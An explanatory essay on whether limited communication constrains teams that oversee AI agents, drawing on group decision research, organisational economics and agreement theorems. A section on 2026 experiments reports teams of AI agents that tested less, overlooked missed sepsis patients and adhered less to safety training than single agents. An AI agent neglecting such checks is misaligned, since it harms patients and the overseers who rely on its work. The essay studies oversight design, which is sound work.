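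Twenty-four students worked in groups of four to choose among three candidates for political office. Each candidate had a positive, neutral or negative rating on 16 characteristics, and each student saw ten of the 16. Each member earned a dollar for every positive rating of the candidate their group chose and lost 50 cents for every negative one, so they had no reason to argue about what the ratings meant. The students studied the ratings for three minutes and then had five minutes to talk, with a blank checklist of all 16 characteristics to fill in.

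Groups found the best candidate in 2 of 18 attempts without their sheets, which is worse than guessing, and in 12 of 12 attempts with them. The third and fifth rounds used the same pattern of ratings, but none of the six groups succeeded in the third round and all six did in the fifth.

Five minutes was enough time to share the facts. At 160 words a minute, a group could say about 800 words, or nearly 17 for each of the 48 ratings. The groups without sheets had the same five minutes but little to share, because students correctly recalled only 33% of what they had read.

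Lightle and colleagues worked out what forgetting alone would do. In the third round, the best candidate, A, had eight positive ratings that were private and four negative ones that everyone saw. The main rival, B, had four positive ratings that everyone saw and four negative ones that were private. Suppose each student remembers any rating with probability *p* and mentions everything they remember. With *s* as before, the average values of the two candidates, judged by what comes up, are

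$$V_A = 8p - 2s, \qquad V_B = 4s - 2p$$

With perfect memory, candidate A is worth \$6 and candidate B \$2. At the actual recall rate of 33.2%, A appears to be worth about \$1.05 and B about \$2.54, so the group chooses the wrong candidate even though nobody withheld information. Students would have needed to remember more than 58% of the ratings to value A above B.

A second experiment, with 32 students, made the task much easier to remember. Each candidate had only seven characteristics, and each student saw four of them. Students now recalled 84.9% of the ratings correctly. If they had simply forgotten the rest, groups should have found 78% of the hidden profiles, but they found only 35% (14 of 40).

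The students had misremembered most of the remaining ratings rather than forgotten them, getting 12.7% wrong and leaving 2.4% blank. When someone misremembered a shared rating, three other people had seen it and could object, and the groups corrected 124 of these 141 mistakes. Nobody else had seen the private ratings, so nobody could correct those from memory. Since the shared facts in a hidden profile favour the wrong option, the group tends to correct mistakes in the case for that option and miss those in the case for the right one.

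In three of the five rounds, one such mistake could erase the best candidate's lead. He was worth \$5 and each rival \$2, because a positive rating now earned \$2 and a negative one cost \$1. If a single student remembered one of his positive ratings as negative, his value fell to \$2. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have succeeded 67% of the time if they could have corrected private mistakes as often as shared ones. Removing the memory bias in favour of the preferred candidate would have raised success to no more than 40.5%.

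The students don't seem to have been reluctant to share. They filled in 60% of the checklists completely, and 93% of groups chose the candidate who came out best, or tied for best, on their own checklist. Settling conflicting memories may also explain some of the time groups spend on facts everyone has already seen.

These experiments are small, and the same students took part in several rounds, so the 40 decisions in the second experiment are not independent. Groups also always had their sheets in the last two rounds, because having them earlier might have alerted students to the trick. Practice could therefore explain some of the improvement, but probably not much of it, since success did not rise steadily over the five rounds of the second experiment, where students never kept their sheets.

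For these groups, the bottleneck was memory. The obvious remedy is to let people bring notes, as most overseers already can. Lightle and colleagues acknowledge that managers usually have their documents with them, but argue that forgetting in the laboratory represents people's limited ability to digest and express what they know in real settings. That seems reasonable for a reviewer with 200 pages of an agent's log, who can't reread them during a meeting. But the reviewer can reopen the log afterwards and correct a private mistake if someone thinks to check it.

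### Holding on to a first opinion

People who have heard all the facts may still not use them well. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) treats discussing information and processing it as separate steps, either of which can be too superficial or too one-sided.

In 2003, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested whether individuals choose the best option once they have seen all the facts. Each participant read some of the facts about a decision, formed a preference, and then read the transcript of a fictional discussion that revealed all the facts but reached no decision. Few participants who had started with a misleading set of facts changed to the best option. They rated facts that supported their first preference as higher in quality than facts that contradicted it, which helped explain why they kept that preference.

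People can do this without meaning to distort anything. They accept a fact that fits what they already believe, but look more closely at one that doesn't. If they check only the unwelcome facts for weaknesses, they will find more weaknesses in them.

In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) point out two problems with the 2003 experiments. In the transcript, the other speakers confirmed the shared facts, which may have made those facts more convincing. The conversational format may also have made the pattern harder to see than it would be in a plain list. They ran two new experiments without these features, and people still stuck to their first preferences. They compared the results with those of real groups and estimated that almost half of all groups would fail even if members exchanged every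 fact and lost nothing through poor coordination.

This comes close to the test of the bottleneck claim in which every member receives everyone else's notes. Nearly half the groups would still get the wrong answer if members shared every fact, so better sharing can't be the whole solution. But groups that have to share the facts themselves usually do worse, so better sharing would still change a good number of decisions, which supports the weak form of the claim.

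People sometimes give up their first preferences more readily. In the fifth round of Lightle and colleagues' first experiment, only 8% of students preferred the best candidate before the discussion, yet all six groups chose him. Every rating had a fixed value in dollars, so students could add up the columns and see that they had been wrong. Faulmüller and colleagues' participants had to judge how much facts mattered, such as whether a professor allows interruptions in lectures, and people can easily disagree about that.

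Evidence about AI systems is often of the second kind. A reviewer who has decided that an agent is careless but harmless can see a password in a shared folder as one more sign of carelessness. A colleague may not change that reviewer's mind by reporting the later login, even with unlimited time to explain it.

The order in which people speak also makes a difference. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 40% of groups solved the hidden profile when members exchanged facts before preferences, but only 7% did when they began with their preferences. In a related experiment, 61% of individuals solved it when they knew nothing of the others' preferences, against 28% of those who had been told them. A committee can make this change without adding a minute to its meeting. (A group that only votes independently also avoids the problem, but its members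 never hear each other's facts.)

### Hidden profiles with an AI facilitator

Two recent experiments added an AI system that ran the discussion without knowing the answer. In both, participants could see their own facts on screen throughout, so memory should have been much less of a problem. Groups without the AI's help still chose correctly only about a third of the time.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a message asking them to share what they knew, some had an untrained human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as a facilitator. The AI wrote to the group every 90 seconds, often calling on people who had said little.

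Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of those without. But only 23% of the groups with the AI chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The facts that groups mentioned were often enough to identify the best city. If groups had used these facts to count each city's good points and subtract the bad ones, 63% of those with the AI and 60% of those without help would have chosen the best city. This count treats every fact as equally important, although a group could sensibly care more about transport than about humidity. Still, the result is evidence against the strong form of the bottleneck claim, because better use of the facts already mentioned could have roughly doubled the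 success rate, while bringing out three more facts made no measurable difference.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had better results in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, where 138 groups of three had to choose the job candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. Their facilitator used GPT-5 to judge after each new message whether stepping in would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or argue against an emerging agreement. The share of groups in which all three members chose the best candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, although the groups exchanged a similar number of messages.

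More sharing explains at most part of this gain. Groups in which the AI wrote to everyone at once shared an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. Groups in which it wrote to each person privately shared 1.9, which was not a significant increase, but they chose correctly just as often as the groups in which it wrote to everyone, in 26 of 46 cases. Groups with either kind of AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Only a unanimous vote counted as success, so some of the gain may have come from members settling their differences.

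A difference between the two tasks may explain the different results. In Alsobay and colleagues' groups, all five people had facts favouring the same wrong city, so each group began with a mistaken consensus. In Córdova and colleagues' groups, each person's facts pointed to a different candidate, so there was no wrong majority to overcome. The facilitators also differed, so it isn't possible to say which difference mattered.

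Both experiments are harder to reconcile with the 12 successes out of 12 that Lightle and colleagues saw when groups kept their sheets. Having the facts in view can't be enough, because Córdova and colleagues' unaided groups had them in view and still left out more than two thirds of the private ones about the best candidate. Those groups had room to share more, since they averaged about 26 messages and could keep chatting after the required five minutes. Lightle and colleagues' students could speak instead of type, and they had a checklist with a space for every rating, which showed them what they had not yet covered. If the checklist made the difference, it worked much like the one that improved trauma handovers, by showing people what to mention.

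### Knowing who knows what

Teams that have worked together for a long time often need little talk. Researchers explain this by two kinds of shared knowledge. A shared mental model is a common and accurate understanding of the task and of how the team works. Transactive memory is a division of labour in which each person remembers one area and the others know whom to ask.

For the team that reviewed the 1,000-page log, a shared mental model might include the rule that any password outside its proper place is serious. Ana would then be less likely to leave out the copied password, and she would not have to explain why it worried her. With transactive memory, she would also know that Ben was checking server logins and could ask him whether anyone had used the password.

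Explaining 200 oddities to the whole team would take six and a quarter hours. If each of the five reviewers instead took each of their 40 oddities only to the colleague most likely to need it, everyone would explain 40 and hear 40 on average, which would take about two and a half hours. But Ana might see the password as a question about backups and take it to the wrong person.

*Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) pooled 107 studies of both kinds of knowledge and found an average correlation of 0.35 with team performance. The correlation was higher, at 0.41, in teams that depend heavily on outsiders, as an oversight board depends on the developers and testers who report to it. Earlier work it cites found transactive memory to be the stronger predictor. A correlation can't show that the knowledge caused the performance, since successful teams may stay together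 longer and get to know each other better. But Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum in which making it clearer who knew what improved both the exchange of information and the decision.

This is evidence against a simple version of the bottleneck claim, because it means a team can improve without more bandwidth if its members know better what to send and to whom. It also fits the weak form of the claim, because knowing whom to ask would be worth little if telling everyone everything took no time or effort.

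But if a team divides up what to remember and only Ben follows the server logins, nobody can correct him when he misremembers one. This is how groups in Lightle and colleagues' second experiment got so many decisions wrong, and why Lightle and colleagues recommend some duplication of effort. A team could have two people read the sections of a log where a mistake would be most serious. This would take more hours of reading, but the team would have someone who can disagree when one reader makes a mistake.

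## What each added overseer costs in coordination

A second reader costs a team more than the hours they spend reading, because somebody has to brief them and somebody has to hear what they found. In a group of *n* people, the number of pairs who might need to talk is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Suppose every pair of overseers talks for 15 minutes a week, and everyone works 40 hours.

| Overseers | Pairs | Talking time for each | Reading time left for the whole team |
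|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 hour | 195 hours |
| 15 | 105 | 3.5 hours | 548 hours |
| 50 | 1,225 | 12.25 hours | 1,388 hours |

In the team of 50, each person spends a day and a half each week talking, but together they still read seven times as much as the team of five. Total reading time peaks at about 80 people. If each pair needs half an hour a week to talk, it peaks at about 40, and a team of 50 reads less than a team of 40.

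Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made the pair count famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He blamed the extra conversations, the work of dividing the tasks again, and the time experienced staff spend training newcomers.

Training time alone can cancel the benefit of adding reviewers. Suppose five reviewers each have 20 hours left before a release decision, and five colleagues join them. If each newcomer needs ten hours of one-to-one briefing, the briefings take 50 of the newcomers' 100 hours and 50 of the original reviewers' 100. The team has 100 hours left for reading, the same as before, but now has 45 pairs of reviewers to coordinate instead of 10.

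Brooks admitted that his law was an outrageous oversimplification. It does not apply to people who can work separately, such as Community Notes raters. Even in a close team, many pairs never need to speak, and a meeting or a shared document reaches many people at once.

Nobody knows beforehand which pairs of reviewers need to talk. If five reviewers split a log evenly, two pages that together reveal a break-in will go to different people about 80% of the time. With 50 reviewers, it is 98%. The evidence is split only slightly more often in the larger team, but any of 1,225 pairs might hold it, instead of 10.

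### Replacing pairs with reports

Most organisations avoid this growth by having people report to managers. If each manager has *k* reports, the number of handovers between *n* reviewers and the top is about

$$d \approx \log_k n$$

because each level has *k* times fewer people than the one below. (Amplification has the same tree shape.) With five reports per manager, rounding up to whole levels:

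| Reviewers | Pairs without managers | Reporting links | Handovers to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 15 | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 62 | 3 |

Fifty reviewers now need 13 managers, but nobody has to listen for long. If all 50 gave a 300-word spoken report directly to one head, the head would listen for 94 minutes. In the tree, managers on the same level listen at the same time, so the news could reach the top after about 23 minutes of talk. But if each level meets only once a day, the news takes about three days, most of it spent waiting for meetings.

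The tree also loses more information. Suppose each handover independently preserves a given fact 80% of the time. If all 50 reviewers report straight to the head, someone ends up with both halves of the break-in 65% of the time. In the tree, this happens 37% of the time, because in half of cases only the head can receive both facts, and each fact takes three handovers to get there.

Dividing the material sensibly reduces this loss. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) surveys models of how firms cope with people's limited capacity to process information. In one model, by Jacques Crémer, the best structure groups a firm's units to make dealings between divisions as predictable as possible. For the log, this might mean giving one team every page that involves passwords, rather than pages 1 to 100.

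A team can also communicate less through management by exception, in which people work alone and call everyone together only when one of them sees something abnormal. But false alarms interrupt larger teams more often. If each overseer raises one on 2% of days, a team of five meets unnecessarily on about 10% of days, a team of 15 on 26% and a team of 50 on 64%. A larger team will probably demand stronger grounds for an alarm, which makes the password that Ana saw even less likely to prompt a meeting.

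### The best shape for a hierarchy

The best hierarchy depends on what makes information hard to handle. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) treats managers as processors of limited capacity and judges an organisation by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to reach a decision.

Here is a simple case. Managers have to find the most serious of *N* incident reports. Reading a report takes one step, and so does hearing a colleague's result. *P* managers divide the reports among themselves. Then half of them pass their worst case to the other half, and they repeat this until one manager has the answer. The delay is

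$$\frac{N}{P} + \log_2 P$$

One manager needs 64 steps to get through 64 reports, while 8 managers need 11, 16 need 8, and 32 need 7. Going from 32 to 64 managers saves no steps, because the extra round of passing on results takes as long as the reading it replaces.

In Radner's fastest hierarchies, people keep working while they wait for reports. Garicano and Prat explain that even the person at the top reads raw material and hears directly from people several levels down.

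In *The Firm as a Communication Network*, Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) start from the time people need to absorb a message. People absorb messages faster if they specialise in one kind of information, so working together is worthwhile when specialising saves more time than communicating takes. The efficient networks in their model are centralised, and people delegate only when overloaded.

Their model assumes that information keeps arriving, so it matters how soon the organisation can start on the next batch. Garicano and Prat illustrate this with a small example. One manager reading four items needs four steps. If two managers read two items each and one then hears the other's result, they need three steps and can start a new batch every three. If both instead report to a head who reads only their summaries, the answer again takes four steps, but a new batch can start every two.

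A committee that decides once about one model is closer to Radner's case, which suggests that its chair should read some transcripts personally. A head who sees only summaries is easier to justify on a team that monitors agents around the clock, because that work is closer to Bolton and Dewatripont's case.

These models assume tasks such as adding numbers or finding the largest, where people can combine partial results without losing anything important. For example, the most serious of 64 incidents is also the most serious in its own pile, so it gets passed on in every round. But Ana's copied password and Ben's login each look harmless, so both would probably be dropped in the first round. A hierarchy that ranks known incidents very well can therefore be poor at connecting clues.

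*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) models a workplace where knowledge takes effort to acquire. Ordinary workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. If first-line reviewers could settle 90% of 1,000 daily alerts, specialists would need to see only 100. When asking for help becomes easier, it is more efficient in the model for workers to know less and ask more.

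There is some real-world support for this. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard (2016) estimate that such a division of labour raises production in law offices by at least 30%, compared with lawyers in the same office not specialising in this way. They call the effect substantial but not dramatic, because lawyers' problems are diverse and often need customised solutions. The estimate comes from a model fitted to data, not an experiment. A further difficulty in oversight is that reviewers have to recognise that a problem is beyond them before they can pass it up.

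As an organisation grows, its information also gets older. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) finds that larger organisations can spread risks and share information, but that processing delays crowd out recent information. This could be serious for overseers of AI agents, which can do a great deal if a warning takes, say, three days to reach the top.

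### Lost coordination and lost effort

The psychologist Ivan Steiner called the gap between what a group could achieve and what it does achieve "process loss". In 1972 he divided it into coordination loss, when people's efforts fit together badly, and motivation loss, when people try less hard. More communication bandwidth mainly helps reduce coordination loss.

In the 1880s, the French engineer Max Ringelmann found that people pulling a rope in groups of eight exerted about half as much force per person as people pulling alone. His measurements could not show how much of the loss came from slacking and how much from pulling at slightly different moments.

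In 1974 Alan Ingham and colleagues separated the effects of reduced effort and poor coordination by blindfolding participants in a rope-pulling task who believed that others were pulling behind them. Because each participant was pulling alone, any drop in force had to come from reduced effort. Force fell by about 15% when participants thought they had two partners, and declined little further in larger imaginary groups.

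Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins ran a similar experiment with shouting in 1979. People in groups of six produced 36% as much sound per person as they did alone. When they only believed that five others were shouting with them, they produced 74%. Lower effort therefore reduced the sound by about a quarter, and poor coordination roughly halved what was left.

Reading logs is very different from pulling and shouting, so these proportions don't carry over. But reviewers can slack too, and their slacking is harder to notice. Steven Karau and Williams pooled 78 studies in 1993 and found that people slacked less when others could evaluate their individual contributions. A review team could record who read each page, which takes hardly any communication.

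### When everyone could act

People can also work hard at their own tasks and still leave a problem to someone else. Darley and Latané studied this diffusion of responsibility in 1968 by having students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, where one of them seemed to have a seizure. Pan (2026) reports in an article on AI product launches that 85% of participants stepped in when they thought nobody else could hear, but only 31% did when they thought four others could.

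The other voices were recordings, so 31% is the rate for one person who believed they were in a group. If five real people had each acted with that probability, independently, at least one would have acted 84% of the time. That is about the same as the rate for a single person who believed they were alone, so four extra bystanders would not have raised the chance that someone acted.

Better communication might have helped here, because participants could not find out whether anyone else had gone for help. In an oversight team, asking "has anyone reported this?" takes two seconds, but someone has to feel responsible enough to ask.

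### Teams of AI agents that checked less

The best recent experiments on responsibility in oversight-like work used AI agents, not people, so they apply to human committees only by analogy. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned Than Individual Agents*, found that teams of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but adhered less to their safety training. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, used five of Anthropic's Claude models to look for the cause.

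In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most \$1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. Either a single agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight coders who could not message one another.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the other two. But the gap did not consistently grow with capability. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the others.

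On the sepsis task, the Mythos Preview teams less often tested the finished program on real data, discovered that it was missing patients, or tried to fix the problem when they found it. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues did not assign the behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove causation. On the recommender task, the behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference, which could be due to chance.

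Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, and have the project manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Across the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The safety lead alone raised it by 26 points, and the written requirements alone by 15.

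A group chat raised it by 13 points on average, which was not statistically significant, but the effect differed greatly between models. The chat closed about nine tenths of the gap with Mythos Preview and did not help at all with Opus 4.6. More communication can thus be nearly enough for one kind of team and useless for another with the same task and structure, and nobody has shown which kind human overseers resemble.

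### Two checkers and a safety committee

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before an organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum uses where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

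The rule does not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then need to comply only if someone substantially modifies them. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

Garicano and Prat describe a model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz that shows what such a rule gains and costs. If each checker accepts a match with probability *s*, independently, the chances of acceptance are

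$$\text{both must accept: } s^2 \qquad\qquad \text{one is enough: } 2s - s^2$$

If two checkers must both accept a match, and each accepts 10% of false matches, together they will accept only 1%. But if each confirms 90% of true matches, together they confirm only 81%. The benefit disappears if they rely on each other and each relaxes enough to accept 32% of false matches, because the pair then accepts about 10%, the same as one careful checker.

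The two checkers need to exchange only a yes or a no, so bandwidth hardly limits them. Talking more could even do harm, because a checker who has heard a colleague's yes may simply agree.

A committee that decides whether to release a model has much more to discuss. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* limits how much its Safety Advisory Group has to discuss by letting the chair make any final decision the group needs, so members don't have to reach agreement. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. It can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The framework dates from April 2025, but in May OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

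Test results pass from staff to the advisory group, then to the chief executive or a delegate, and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. If each handover preserved 80% of the relevant facts, about half would reach the committee. Under the framework, the advisory group can get around parts of this chain by asking for outside opinions, and the committee can do so by requiring information from leadership.

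Radner's model suggests that someone near the top should also read raw test results. Paul Christiano, who co-developed iterated amplification, is well equipped to do so, and the OpenAI Foundation says he has joined the board.

Giving the final decision to one person should reduce diffusion of responsibility. But Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead was responsible for safety and also had the power to fix problems. At OpenAI, the advisory group is responsible for safety, but the final decision belongs to the chief executive, who also answers for the rest of the business. The board committee comes closer to combining responsibility and power, since it can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025), but it depends heavily on what others tell it.

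Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works in practice. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

After OpenAI dismissed them, safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote a letter to its oversight committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say the handling of their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they argue that the people closest to the risks must be able to work in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways" with each other and with outside experts. The letter gives only their side of the dispute. If they are right about the fear, longer meetings and shorter chains of command would do little to make people speak up.

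## How much must be said before people agree

Adding overseers to a team multiplies the number of conversations, but the total time spent talking also depends on how long each one has to last. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how much conversation is needed in an ideal case, where honest people who reason perfectly compare their estimates until they agree. These people need surprisingly little, however much each of them knows.

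### Aumann's theorem

A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every way the world might be, and updates it by the rules of probability after learning something new. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians with the same prior can't agree to disagree. If their estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. (Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.)

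This is true even if neither person has any idea what evidence the other has seen, because an estimate from an honest and competent colleague is itself evidence.

Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of having a major fault and a 50% chance of having a minor one. The major fault adds two thirds to the probability of an accident, and the minor fault one third. Ana has checked for the major fault and found it, while Ben has checked for the minor fault and ruled it out.

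| | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before they talk | 83% | 33% |
| After Ana says "83%" | 83% | 67% |
| After Ben says "67%" | 67% | 67% |

Ben can tell from Ana's number that she found the major fault, because otherwise she would have said 17%. Ana can tell from his reply that he found nothing, because otherwise he would have said 100%. Both reach the right answer without mentioning a fault. Aaronson uses the same arithmetic in *The Complexity of Agreement* to show that information sometimes has to travel both ways.

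### A limit on the length of the conversation

Aumann's theorem does not give the length of the conversation. Aaronson suspected that it might be absurdly long, which would explain why honest, rational people go on disagreeing. In 2005 he proved that it doesn't have to be. If two Bayesians with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimates, the number of announcements they need is at most

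$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here *ε* is the largest difference they are willing to accept, and *δ* is the chance that they end up further apart than that. The formula does not depend on how much each person knows.

The proof tracks the average square of a person's estimate, taken over all the ways the world might be. This average rises as estimates become better informed and move away from the middle. As long as the two people have at least a *δ* chance of being more than *ε* apart, each announcement raises the average by more than *δε*². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average can't exceed 1, and the chance of being more than *ε* apart must fall below *δ* within 1/(*δε*²) announcements.

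| Accepted difference (*ε*) | Chance of missing it (*δ*) | Most announcements needed | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 25% | 64 | 11 minutes |
| 10 points | 10% | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 1 point | 10% | 100,000 | 278 hours |

Limiting the number of announcements does not limit the number of bits, because an exact estimate could have endless decimal places. But Aaronson shows that two bits per message are enough. Each person says only whether their estimate is higher than, lower than or close to the estimate of an onlooker who knows only what has been said. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(*δε*²), although the proof multiplies this expression by about 3,000, which Aaronson did not try to reduce.

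Aaronson's result counts against the bottleneck claim. Doubling the length of an agent's log doubles the time needed to read it, but doesn't change the upper limit on how much two overseers must say to agree about it. If they met Aaronson's conditions and still disagreed after a long enough discussion, slow communication could not be the reason.

The result extends to larger groups. *N* people need on the order of $Nd^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, where *d* is the number of steps a message takes between the two people who are furthest apart. If 50 people all talk to one chair, *d* is 2. If they pass messages one way around a ring, *d* is 49, and the limit is about 600 times as high.

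Aaronson's conditions are demanding, however. Each person has to know what the other would conclude from any possible evidence. Each also has to expect to bring the other round completely, on average, which few people do when they start an argument. If Ben thinks a claim is 5% likely and Ana says 90%, she should expect him to move, on average, all the way to 90%.

Computation is a bigger obstacle than communication. Aaronson also designed a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate a perfect Bayesian. It requires little communication, but the computation grows exponentially with 1/(*δ*³*ε*⁶). That expression equals 512 even when *δ* and *ε* are both one half, so the procedure is infeasible.

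### Agreement without perfect reasoning

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same limit with much weaker assumptions. In its main example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss a new patient every day. They take turns giving predictions until they agree, and then learn the patient's outcome.

The doctor and the model both have to be "conversation calibrated". If the model is calibrated, the predicted outcome happens on 70% of the days on which the doctor said 50% and the model then replied 70% in the same round of the conversation. The doctor has to meet the same standard. Neither needs a prior, and software can enforce the standard for the model.

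On all but a fraction *δ* of days, they then agree within 1/(*δε*²) rounds. Their final predictions are also more accurate, on average, than either's first predictions. If they exchange recommended actions instead of numbers, they need only 1/(*δε*) rounds. With *δ* and *ε* both at 0.1, that is 100 rounds instead of 1,000. This is encouraging for overseers, who usually choose between a few actions such as approving, correcting or stopping.

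But people become calibrated by finding out how often they were right. A team that reviews hundreds of routine alerts a week can get that feedback, while a committee that judges whether a new model could cause a catastrophe gets very little.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Aaronson's limit is on how long people take to agree, and they can agree on something badly wrong. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and have to estimate the probability that the bits differ. Knowing only their own bit doesn't help, so they both say 50%. They agree at once, and could repeat "50%" forever without learning anything. If Alice told Bob her bit, he would know the answer.

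Ana and Ben's log can produce the same failure. Suppose the company uses 16 passwords, all equally likely to turn up. Ana sees the agent copy one of them, and Ben sees a program log in with one. Each puts the chance that the other saw the same one at 1 in 16, or about 6%, whichever password they saw. They agree that a break-in is unlikely and move on, although one of them could have told the other which password they saw in four bits.

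Ana and Ben stop too early because nothing in their estimates shows that there is more to say. They have enough capacity, since the missing message takes less than a second. The students in Stasser and Titus's example were in much the same position when they all arrived preferring the wrong option. A committee that ends discussion as soon as everyone agrees will make this mistake regularly, even if a faster channel lets it agree sooner.

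Frongillo and colleagues found a condition under which agreement does imply accuracy. Roughly, each person's information has to be worth less to someone who already has the other's. They call such information substitutes. Let *e* be the average squared distance between an estimate and the estimate of someone who knew everything both people know. Use $e_0$ for a person with no private information, $e_A$ and $e_B$ for a person with only Ana's or only Ben's, and $e_{AB}$ for a person with both. The condition is

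$$e_B - e_{AB} \;\le\; e_0 - e_A$$

The left side is how much Ana's information helps someone who already has Ben's, and the right side is how much it helps someone who has neither. The inequality has to hold at the start and after any narrowing of the possibilities that a conversation could cause.

With the two random bits, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0, so the condition fails. In the example with the major and minor faults, both sides are 1/9, so the condition only just holds, and Ana and Ben's agreement was accurate. The condition holds most easily when two people have seen the same thing, because the second person's information then adds nothing.

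So reviewers can trust their agreement most when their evidence overlaps, and least when each person's evidence is informative only in combination with the others'. But teams often divide up the material to avoid having members read the same pages.

### Questions that need long messages

Communication complexity is the study of how many bits people must exchange to get an answer right. For some questions the number is very large, and Aaronson gives an extreme case. Alice and Bob each hold *n* bits, and a table filled in at random gives the answer for every combination. To get within 0.1 of the answer with high probability, they need to exchange on the order of *n* bits. They can agree with each other after far fewer bits, because they can agree without finding the answer.

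Set disjointness is a more natural example. Suppose Ana has a list of all the passwords an agent copied, and Ben has a list of all those it used to log in. They want to know whether any password is on both lists. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved that if there are *n* possible passwords, any method with a small chance of error sometimes requires Ana and Ben to exchange a number of bits proportional to *n*, even though the answer is only yes or no.

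Ana could send one bit for each possible password to say whether it is on her list. With a million passwords, that would take 28 hours at 10 bits per second. By the theorem, no method can shorten this by more than a constant factor in the hardest cases, where both lists are long and share at most one password.

If Ana's list has only 40 passwords, she can name each one in about 20 bits and finish in 80 seconds. Other questions take few bits to answer even when the material is enormous. To check whether they have identical copies of a log, Ana and Ben can compare a 40-bit fingerprint computed from each copy by a randomly chosen rule. With a good rule, two different logs have about a one in a trillion chance of getting the same fingerprint.

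The amount of material is therefore a poor guide to how much overseers need to say. The bottleneck claim is strongest for questions like set disjointness with long lists, where the importance of an item on one list could depend on any item on the other. Even then, Ana could give Ben her list as a file and let a program compare the two. Communication remains a limit when the items are ones a program can't match, such as vague suspicions about an agent's motives.

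### Finding a short message that helps

In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (August 2026) study when people can find a conversation that is both short and useful. In their model, Alice and Bob each observe something and send messages, and then Charlie, who has seen only those messages, chooses an action. All three want the best outcome. This models a release decision better than two people comparing estimates does, because the action is what counts.

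Finding the right message can be hard even if one bit is enough. If Alice could have observed any of 100 things, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules for which observations should make her send a 1. Checking a billion of these rules every second would take about 40 trillion years.

Bedaywi and colleagues avoid this search by sorting the possible observations into a small number of groups, chosen so that any short conversation would go about the same if people reported only the group. They then work out what to say about the groups. If some ideal conversation of *c* bits leads to good decisions, their method finds a conversation that leads to decisions nearly as good. The length of that conversation does not depend on how many things Alice and Bob could have observed.

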